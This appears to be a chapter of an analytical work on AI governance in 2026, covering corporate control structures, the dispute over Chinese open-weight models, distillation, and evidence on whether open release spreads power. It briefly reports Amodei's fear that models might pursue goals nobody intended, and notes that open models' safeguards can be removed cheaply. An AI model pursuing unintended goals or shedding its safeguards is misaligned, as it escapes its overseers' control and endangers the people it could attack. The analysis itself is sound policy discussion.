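Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune reported that month that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and that its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares. A single share, held through a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

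This structure would protect a bad decision as well as it would protect one like withholding Mythos Preview, because shareholders who wanted the revenue couldn't force the company to sell the model. The trust is the main check on the founders, but its trustees choose their own successors, and its powers can be amended. Although the seven founders share control, their hold is firmer than the one Musk asked for at OpenAI in 2017, when he expected his control to shrink as the board grew.

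When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it kept a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. The Foundation appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors, and it received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But at the time, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

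The attorneys general of California and Delaware had set conditions for allowing OpenAI's restructuring. One requires the company's directors to put its mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions. Voters elect both officials, so people in those two states have a limited, indirect say in how OpenAI uses its power over releases.

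## The dispute over Chinese open models, July to December 2026

The US government had shut down Fable 5 in June by writing to one company. It could not do the same with open-weight models from China, because nobody can switch off downloaded copies. In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot also called it the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters, according to *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The release rattled investors because earlier Chinese open models had typically been cheaper than the leading American ones but clearly weaker, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026).

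By June, a panel of several government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with certain technology without a licence. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. After Kimi K3 came out, officials discussed ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without an outright ban, including limits on government purchasing and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios report. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies had stolen intellectual property and could sanction them if they had.

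Placement on the Entity List would probably have done little about models already in circulation. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was on the list, yet anyone could download its newest model in September.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from 25 companies and organisations, urged policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, and Jensen Huang shared the letter in the first post on his new X account. The letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot, or use the word "democracy". But its main claims concern wider use, wider development and wider sharing of profits, so the signatories were making the democratic argument in other terms.

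The signatories first argued for access, writing that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. Airbnb is good evidence for this. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One version powers an assistant for guests and hosts that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But many clinics and schools, unlike Airbnb, have no engineers or money for servers. The signatories partly conceded this by asking the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

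They also argued that open weights increase competition, which keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Several companies can host the same open model, so a customer who dislikes one host's price can move to another. The argument is much weaker for chips, because wider use of open models increases demand for chips, and Nvidia leads that market.

Open models may not earn much for their developers either. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path* cites figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, according to which open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue. Users save a great deal, but developers who give models away may struggle to pay for the next one unless they have another reason to fund it, such as Nvidia's interest in selling chips or Meta's in advertising.

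The letter also says customers will have more control, because an organisation that runs its own copy can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and avoid getting locked into one supplier. That control does not extend to later versions of the model. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It told investigators that it could switch away from most of the models it uses, but that replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take six months.

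Licences can change between versions too. Some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to a joint report by two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Meta put a similar clause in the Llama 2 licence in 2023. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese models can carry Communist Party ideology and security flaws into foreign systems even when nobody in Beijing intervenes. Users can retrain a model to remove censorship they know about, as Perplexity did with R1, but hidden flaws are harder to remove because someone has to find them first.

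Finally, the signatories argued that openness makes AI safer. They admitted that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it. They compared this with open-source software, which has become more secure because people can inspect it.

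The comparison with open-source software only partly works. Programmers can read source code to see what it does, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Researchers learn about a model mostly by running it, and outsiders can do some of that through an API. When programmers publish a fix for a flaw in open-source software, users have good reason to install it, but a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards won't install an update that restores them. As EleutherAI argued in 2021, open weights do allow research that an API doesn't, such as studying a model's internal workings or retraining it to see which safeguards survive.

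The signatories also wrote that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks on software flaws by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House committees add that someone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The Zhipu release supported the signatories' argument, because any small company that Anthropic had left out of Project Glasswing could now use a comparable tool, but it also gave criminals the same access.

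In 2024, NTIA hoped that the lag between a closed model gaining a dangerous ability and an open model matching it would give governments time to prepare. For this ability, the lag was about five months.

### Who signed, and what they sell

None of the first 25 signatories made its money mainly from a closed frontier model of its own. James (2026) goes further in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, writing that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. But Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, and Meta had been withholding the weights of its leading model, Muse Spark, since April, though that model trailed the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

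Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend of 25 and 26 July after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

| Company | When it signed | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 24 July | Sells the chips that run open and closed models |
| Microsoft | 24 July | Rents out computers and sells access to other companies' models |
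| Meta | 24 July | Sells advertising and gains when models are cheap |
| Hugging Face | 24 July | Hosts open models and sells services for them |
| OpenAI | 25–26 July | Sells closed models, and published gpt-oss in 2025 |
| Google | 25–26 July | Sells closed models and cloud computing |
| Amazon | By 2 August | Sells cloud computing |
| DoorDash | By 3 August | Uses Chinese open models in its own business |
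| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models |

Most of the early signatories would gain from the policy they recommended. Shepard points out that open models could increase the use of AI worldwide and so raise Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had already published hundreds of models before it presented the argument to Washington. But those releases also made its chips more useful, and no private messages have come out that would distinguish belief in the argument from commercial interest.

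The letter's requests are also addressed only to policymakers and commit the signatories to nothing, so OpenAI could sign it without publishing another model. This probably helps explain why OpenAI and Google changed their minds in two days, although the merits of open weights had not changed. A company that did not sign looked as though it wanted the government to remove its cheaper competitors. A columnist in Fast Company Middle East remained sceptical of the enthusiasm of Zuckerberg, Huang and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, and doubted that Silicon Valley's investors would pay for open models without new ways to make money from them.

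### Amodei's reply

Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. On 27 July Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear, as in his January essay, was that an authoritarian government would take the lead in AI. He wrote that publishing a model's weights doesn't affect this danger, because the worst model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret for the People's Liberation Army. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would pursue goals nobody intended. He thought open models from any country were probably riskier in this respect. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help,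 because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks.

He proposed three measures instead:

1. Sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Act against industrial-scale distillation of American models.
3. Require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones from start-ups and universities.

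Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition "at least for some use cases". He denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where he had already argued that defence is much slower than attack. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

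The letter also supported evaluation, but it called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A government following the letter would let a developer publish a model and then respond to any harm, while one following Amodei would test the model first. The difference is modest for a closed model, which the company can withdraw, but it matters much more for an open one, because people already have copies by the time the harm is demonstrated.

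Compulsory testing could therefore amount to a ban on the strongest open models, depending on what the tests measure. Many open models might pass a test of whether they are safe as released, but a model as good at cyberattacks as Zhipu's would presumably fail a test of whether it stays safe after someone spends a few thousand dollars removing its safeguards. Opponents of SB 1047 raised nearly the same objection in 2024. Amodei answers that testing should determine whether the added risk is real and whether developers can reduce it. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts as one possible way to make open models safer.

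Amodei's plan would also be hard to apply to the models that started the dispute. The United States can require Amazon or Meta to submit a model for testing, but it can't require Moonshot to, so a purely American rule would burden the domestic alternatives to Kimi K3 but not Kimi K3 itself. Amodei recognised this, writing that testing would have to be global and that China might agree to limited co-operation because biological weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also wanted mandatory safety tests for all models, whatever their country of origin.

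Anthropic had a commercial motive for its position. It sells closed models at premium prices and was preparing to list its shares, with a valuation of $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. All three of Amodei's measures would hold back Chinese competitors, so if they worked, Anthropic wouldn't need a ban to protect its business.

But Amodei had argued for chip controls and compulsory tests well before Kimi K3 came out. He also publicly rejected the measure that would have protected Anthropic's American sales most directly, while acknowledging that it would protect them. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, and he still supported them after the government used a safety finding to shut down Anthropic's models in June. Safety was therefore probably more than a pretext, though a company can sincerely hold a view for years partly because the view has never done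 it much harm. Signing the letter would have been easier, and Anthropic's refusal drew considerable hostility in Washington and Silicon Valley.

### The quarrel over distillation

The two sides came closest to accusing each other of bad faith over distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. This gives the new model much of the same ability for far less computing power, and it works better if the developer can also collect the stronger model's reasoning.

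Companies routinely distill their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. Distilling a competitor's model isn't in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid their customers to use the outputs to build competing models. The letter's signatories called distillation a widely used technique in a long tradition of learning from earlier work. They accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models were a legitimate concern, and wanted narrow legal and commercial remedies. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found this support for distillation the only surprising thing in the letter.

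Amodei said he also wanted narrow remedies, so they nominally agreed, but they differed about how much is at stake. Amodei relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. By that reasoning China, which has far fewer chips, shouldn't be able to come close to the American frontier. He says it has done so partly by distilling, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier but not past it.

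In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. The House committees wrote that federal investigators had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. This involves lying about who you are to get round a supplier's terms, so it goes beyond learning from something anyone can observe, which is how Zuckerberg had defended distillation in August.

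It is harder to say how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better defences against distillation would slow Chinese open models if the official is right. If it is only one of several factors, the models will keep improving, and a campaign against distillation will mostly inconvenience American start-ups that use the technique lawfully.

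Anthropic was in an awkward position to complain, as its critics told Axios, because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The two cases differ, since authors publish books for people to read, whereas Anthropic's terms explicitly prohibit training a competitor. But a writer whose pirated book helped to train Claude might reasonably feel that Anthropic was late to recognize the importance of other people's work. Chinese officials and Su defended distillation as a normal technique. Moonshot's own government could be expected to say this, but Microsoft and Nvidia had also signed on to the same position.

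Anthropic acted without waiting for a law. In October it introduced what it called "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

### Two letters and who owns AI

Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the leading AI companies published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures at first. By 2 August there were 1,324, including those of Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

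They worried that AI would speed up its own improvement while competition kept any one company from slowing down. This resembles the first step of the fast-takeoff argument that Sutskever summarised for Musk in 2016, and by 2026 there was evidence for it. Willison mentions that Anthropic writes 80% of its code with its own Claude Code tool, and that OpenAI used one of its models to cut the cost of running its services by 20%. Pachocki and Altman had written in June that OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI researcher, so Pachocki was asking for a way to slow something his company was racing to build. Someone who thinks a race is dangerous and can't stop it alone has good reason to ask for outside enforcement, so his request wasn't necessarily hypocritical.

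A person can consistently support both letters, wanting ordinary models spread widely and the strongest ones developed more slowly. The letters conflict only where open models approach the frontier. If the closed laboratories slowed down and Moonshot didn't, Kimi would catch up. If governments agreed that everyone should slow down, they would also need rules about who may train or publish a model strong enough to do AI research. The open-weights letter calls for "keeping the frontier plural", which such an agreement would at least make harder.

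In *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, written for the news site Truthout, Tim Scott (2026) argues that the two letters describe two tiers of the same industry. Open models spread through the economy in the lower tier, while a few companies keep the strongest models, the chips and the data centres in the upper tier. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the first letter, and some of their employees signed the second. Neither group asked whether companies should own the technology or whether the public may refuse it.

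On this view, open weights give people access to a corporate product but no say over the data, labour or computers behind it. The "pacing" letter doesn't specify who would decide that development must slow down, or what would stop the largest laboratories from shaping the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Scott also notes that neither letter mentions the workers who label data for these systems, many of them in poorer countries.

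This description is mostly right. Both letters address policymakers, and neither proposes giving the public a vote. The open-weights signatories asked for public spending on computing power and shared datasets, but companies would still own the models that people built with them. Scott's own remedy, public or worker governance of AI, would take much longer than meeting either letter's requests. In the meantime, holding a copy of a model is considerably different from renting access to one. Moonshot can't cut off a university that has downloaded Kimi K3, even though the university doesn't own the company. Scott accepts that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries some genuine independence.

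### The dissident's laptop

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that open weights matter for democracy because they help people oppose dictators. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, he imagines a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government may demand them, and a spy or rogue employee may steal them. If she runs a model on her own machine, her questions never leave it.

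He adds that closed services usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which rules out billions of people. Nobody, he says, can stop her from downloading a model. The Human Rights Foundation has given AI assistants to dozens of activists, including Leopoldo López of Venezuela and Roya Mahboob of Afghanistan. Activists have used such tools to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet.

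Gladstein admits that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the personal assistants activists need. Stronger models need expensive hardware that few dissidents have at home. Muse Spark Open, for example, requires two high-end desktop computers. A local model also doesn't protect people if the police seize their laptops or are already reading their messages.

The most serious objection is that her government can download the same model, and may gain more from it than she does because it has the data centres, the police files and the staff to connect them. Scott makes the general point that a model that supports independent research can also help governments monitor and classify people. A dictator who downloads a model also has the same protection from foreign interference that she has, because Moonshot can't retrieve the weights, whereas OpenAI can close a secret police force's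 account.

Open models help some dictators more than others. China's government has strong AI companies of its own and would lose little if everyone else stopped publishing models. Without open models, a poorer autocracy might have to buy surveillance tools from a foreign company, which could sometimes refuse. But many companies don't refuse, and many sold surveillance tools to such governments long before AI. A state with money can usually find another seller. A dissident who relies on an open model to keep her plans private has no such alternative. So a ban on open models would probably hurt her more than her government, though publishing stronger and stronger models doesn't clearly favour her.

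She also doesn't need the strongest model. Planning a protest or building a website takes a competent assistant, the sort of model Amodei calls a public good and would exempt from tests. Gladstein's argument is a strong reason to protect ordinary open models, but it hardly applies to a model that can write cyberattacks. He is also wrong to suggest that the leading American companies were trying to stop open weights in general, since OpenAI and Google had signed Huang's letter and Amodei had opposed a ban.

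### From September to December

On 3 September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Most developers go there to find open models, and more than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models. Its owner could therefore influence which models people find and which chips those models run on most easily. Huang cited the July letter and promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips.

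Nvidia had not yet bought Hugging Face by December, although some reports implied that it had. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) expected the deal to close in the first half of 2027. In October the Justice Department began examining whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Developers could move elsewhere if Nvidia broke its promise, and Mistral once released a model without using a central site. But moving millions of models and their users would be slow, and Huang's promise will last only as long as Nvidia has an interest in keeping it. Six weeks earlier he had signed a letter warning against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers".

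On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to letting foreigners use them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that developers have already published and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

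Beijing evidently wants to keep exporting open models. But the state can refuse even a simplified licence, so a Chinese developer might no longer decide alone whether to publish its next model. Whether Liang Wenfeng could keep his promise never to close DeepSeek's models would then depend partly on officials. This is the best evidence so far for the American worry about dependence, and it weakens China's claim to be the country that shares. People who have already downloaded the models would keep them.

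Congress produced the most detailed American proposals. Two House committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the inquiry extended to consumer apps and business software. The committees' report of 20 November compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. The committees also cited attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn, in which an intruder reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

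The comparison with Huawei is useful for understanding cost but misleading about control. A carrier depends on Huawei to maintain its equipment, while Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers and sends nothing to Alibaba. The committees themselves accepted that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going straight to China. The Korean attack shows that criminals use open models, which was not in dispute, but barring DoorDash from using DeepSeek would not have protected a bank in Seoul. Amodei had made that point in July.

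The committees' 12 recommendations included barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and having companies record which models their products contain. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the committees also wanted an American open-weight initiative. This was nearly what Huang's coalition had asked for. Two Republican chairmen who wanted less Chinese AI in the United States had concluded that the country needed more open models, because closed American ones were too expensive to replace the Chinese ones.

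The executive branch did less. Zhou found that by mid-October it had added no further Chinese open-model developers to the Entity List over distillation and had issued no general policy on the practice. In November, officials at the Treasury and the White House science office discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure would fill a gap, since downloading a free model leaves no payment to trace.

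The one binding step was a Commerce Department rule on remote access to American technology, issued in November and mentioned in the Fortune commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance had been using remote access to train models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. In September, Khawam (2026) had argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if applied at the right points, even though a developer loses control of weights once it has published them. Chips and computing time are such points, because a government can still keep them from a developer that has yet to train its next model.

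Washington had chosen, for the time being, something close to Amodei's first measure, and the signatories had avoided the ban they feared. Nobody has published the administration's reasons. In June it held off blacklisting DeepSeek because it was concerned about friction with Beijing, not because of the benefits of openness. Many of the country's largest technology companies had since signed the letter, and when Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, he had enough influence that President Trump pressed for his return. Friction with Beijing and the companies' influence explain the restraint better than an argument about sharing power does, although that argument gave the companies a respectable way to ask for it.

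On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it offered as an American alternative to the Chinese ones. The Rundown AI reported that month that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Kimi model was about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six. An American company could now replace Kimi with a domestic open model, though by Raschka's estimate the replacement would be about three months less advanced.

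## Whether open release has spread power

Defenders of open models, from Mostaque in 2022 to Huang in 2026, have claimed that publishing weights keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. That could mean that people can use AI without asking permission, can bargain with their suppliers, or have a say in what AI companies do. Researchers have measured a good deal about the first two but almost nothing about the third.

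### Who uses open models

The World Economic Forum's estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American businesses' API use comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In November 2025, Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies that already use it. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and checked them against published accounts. It concluded that Anthropic received 40% of the money, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Open models had 11%, down from 19% a year earlier.

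The 88% therefore covers spending by American businesses in late 2025, and leaves out consumers and the rest of the world. Because open models are cheaper, their share of spending is also smaller than their share of use. A company that did half its AI work on an open model, at a fifth of the price of a closed one, would spend only about 17% of its AI budget on the open model.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which it put in first place. Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, surveyed the chief information officers of 100 of the world's largest companies and put OpenAI first with 56% of spending, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those executives expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share 89% of the market in 2026. The surveys differ on which company leads, but both put three companies' combined share of spending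 at nearly nine-tenths.

Open models do much better when measured by the amount of text processed. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). OpenRouter is a poor sample, though, because its customers are unusual and many of them go there for models that have no API elsewhere. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues reported in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API in late March. But that compares a summer figure for Fireworks with a spring figure for OpenAI in a fast-growing market.

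A survey of developers helps reconcile these results. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, meaning real use by customers or staff, compared with 63% for closed models. The rates for open and closed models were almost the same at small businesses (53% and 54%) but further apart at large enterprises (57% and 73%). So most of the closed models' lead in production use comes from big companies, which are also the ones that investors survey.

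Mozilla asked 1,411 developers what made open models difficult. The most common answers were the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

These market shares do not measure political power. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, the year it announced Stargate and became a partner of the Emirati government. Chinese open models had about 1% of the same market in 2025, yet DeepSeek's R1 had by then pushed OpenAI to publish weights and Beijing to adopt open source as policy. Governments listen to companies that can build data centres, supply armies or embarrass a rival country, and a company can do any of these with few paying customers. Even if open models took 80% of the market, their developers would still decide what to publish, and voters would have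 no more say than before.

### Who makes them

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of who makes open models. Several of the team work at Hugging Face, which gave them its full download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

Raw download counts are misleading because automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody uses. One popular program, for example, downloads a small Meta model every time its developers test it. The team therefore counted at most one download per user per day and, for most purposes, only downloads of models less than a year old.

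Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then collapsed, mostly after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion and thousands of people began adapting it. The share from all companies fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share from people with no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%.

Many of those people were adapting someone else's model, so the original developer arguably still held the power. To check this, the team credited each download of an adapted version to the model it was adapted from. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 still rose from 20% to more than 50%. This is the best evidence that open release has spread development.

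The trend partly reversed in 2025. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market of many tiny suppliers scores close to 0. Menlo's three leaders would score about 0.28 (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²). For open models, this measure fell after 2022 and started rising in 2025 as downloads shifted to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Together they had 14% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. Chinese developers had 17.1% of those downloads and American developers 15.8%, though unaffiliated users and international online groups had more than either.

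Users also came to rely on groups that repackage models to run on ordinary computers. Three of these groups accounted for more than 22% of the year's downloads. Companies have also moved to buy the platforms where people find models. Mozilla notes that Stripe, the payments company, agreed to buy OpenRouter on 19 August 2026, two weeks before Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

Downloaded models became less open over the period. In 2022, 79% of downloads were of models whose training data was disclosed and available, but by 2025 about 39% were. People could run and adapt more models but knew less about how developers had made them.

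Download counts don't show how much a model is used. A bank that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. The median model downloaded in 2025 was also small, with 406 million parameters, about a quarter of the size of GPT-2. The mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of users downloaded much larger models. The study therefore shows development spreading mainly among people who adapt models or work with small ones.

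### Whether open models hold down prices

Customers gain bargaining power from open models if they can credibly threaten to switch. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies, by Demirer and colleagues and by Nagle and Yue, which found that open models cost 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. Demirer and colleagues also found that open models' share of one marketplace changed with their relative price and abilities, so some customers do switch.

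Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models accounted for 80% of use and 95% of revenue. Few customers would pay several times as much for a closed model if they thought an open one could replace it. Some can't easily run an open model, and others want the strongest model at almost any price. Menlo observes that buyers of AI for coding care little about price and will pay for better performance. Open models therefore probably hold down prices most for work that a slightly older model can do, and least for work that needs the most capable models.

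Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Open models may have contributed, but chips and software also improved, and closed companies were undercutting one another. Open models can also become more expensive. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first increase in an open model's list price. Competing hosts limit what DeepSeek can charge, as Liang told investors in May, but they didn't prevent this increase.

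Björkegren looked for evidence in financial markets. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open models and tracked rates for 15 trading days before and after each of 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one. Neither the models' quality nor whether they were Chinese made a meaningful difference.

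This may mean that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. They might think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that more companies will borrow to build their own systems if the weights are free. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and it assumes that companies don't time their releases around other news that moves interest rates. The evidence that the rise around open releases departed from the existing trend was also weaker than the evidence that the two groups differed. A more direct test of power would be whether shares in the big American AI companies fall when someone publishes a strong open model. Björkegren found hints that they do, but the results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

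### How far behind open models are

The gap in ability between open and closed models limits how much open models can do for their users. Researchers usually measure it by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's test score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores models from different years on the same scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without another open model overtaking it.

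The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. By the same method, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. In June 2026, the engineer Jamie Dborin extended the trend line on a similar index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, then averaged 18 separate tests and found an almost flat line at just under five months. On 3 December, Kimi was three months behind.

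The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones also depends on the statistical standard and the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag from January to May 2026 at four months if an open model only has to be statistically indistinguishable from the closed one, and at six if it has to score higher. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are secret. The lag may be longer on private tests because developers tune open models more to the public ones.

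Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model six to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks in October. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly earlier open models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these estimates are probably too low, because laboratories use their strongest models internally before releasing them or never release them.

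A lag of three to ten months matters more to some users than to others. A school that wants help marking essays loses almost nothing by using a model several months old. But if the fast-takeoff argument is right, a few months could be decisive.

### Who has the chips

Computing power has spread much less than weights have. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures count chips by location, not by who owns or rents them. ByteDance, for example, trains models in South-East Asia, and an Emirati fund has invested in Stargate. The figures still support the point Widder and colleagues made in *Nature*, that publishing a model does not spread most of the resources needed to build one. Ahmed and Wahed described a similar divide in computing power among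 universities in 2020.

Limited computing power hasn't stopped open developers from staying close behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it calls the figure speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, less than a tenth as many. Six months after GPT-5 came out, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Developers who come later can use better methods and other people's discoveries, and Amodei would add that they can distil the leader's model. These figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

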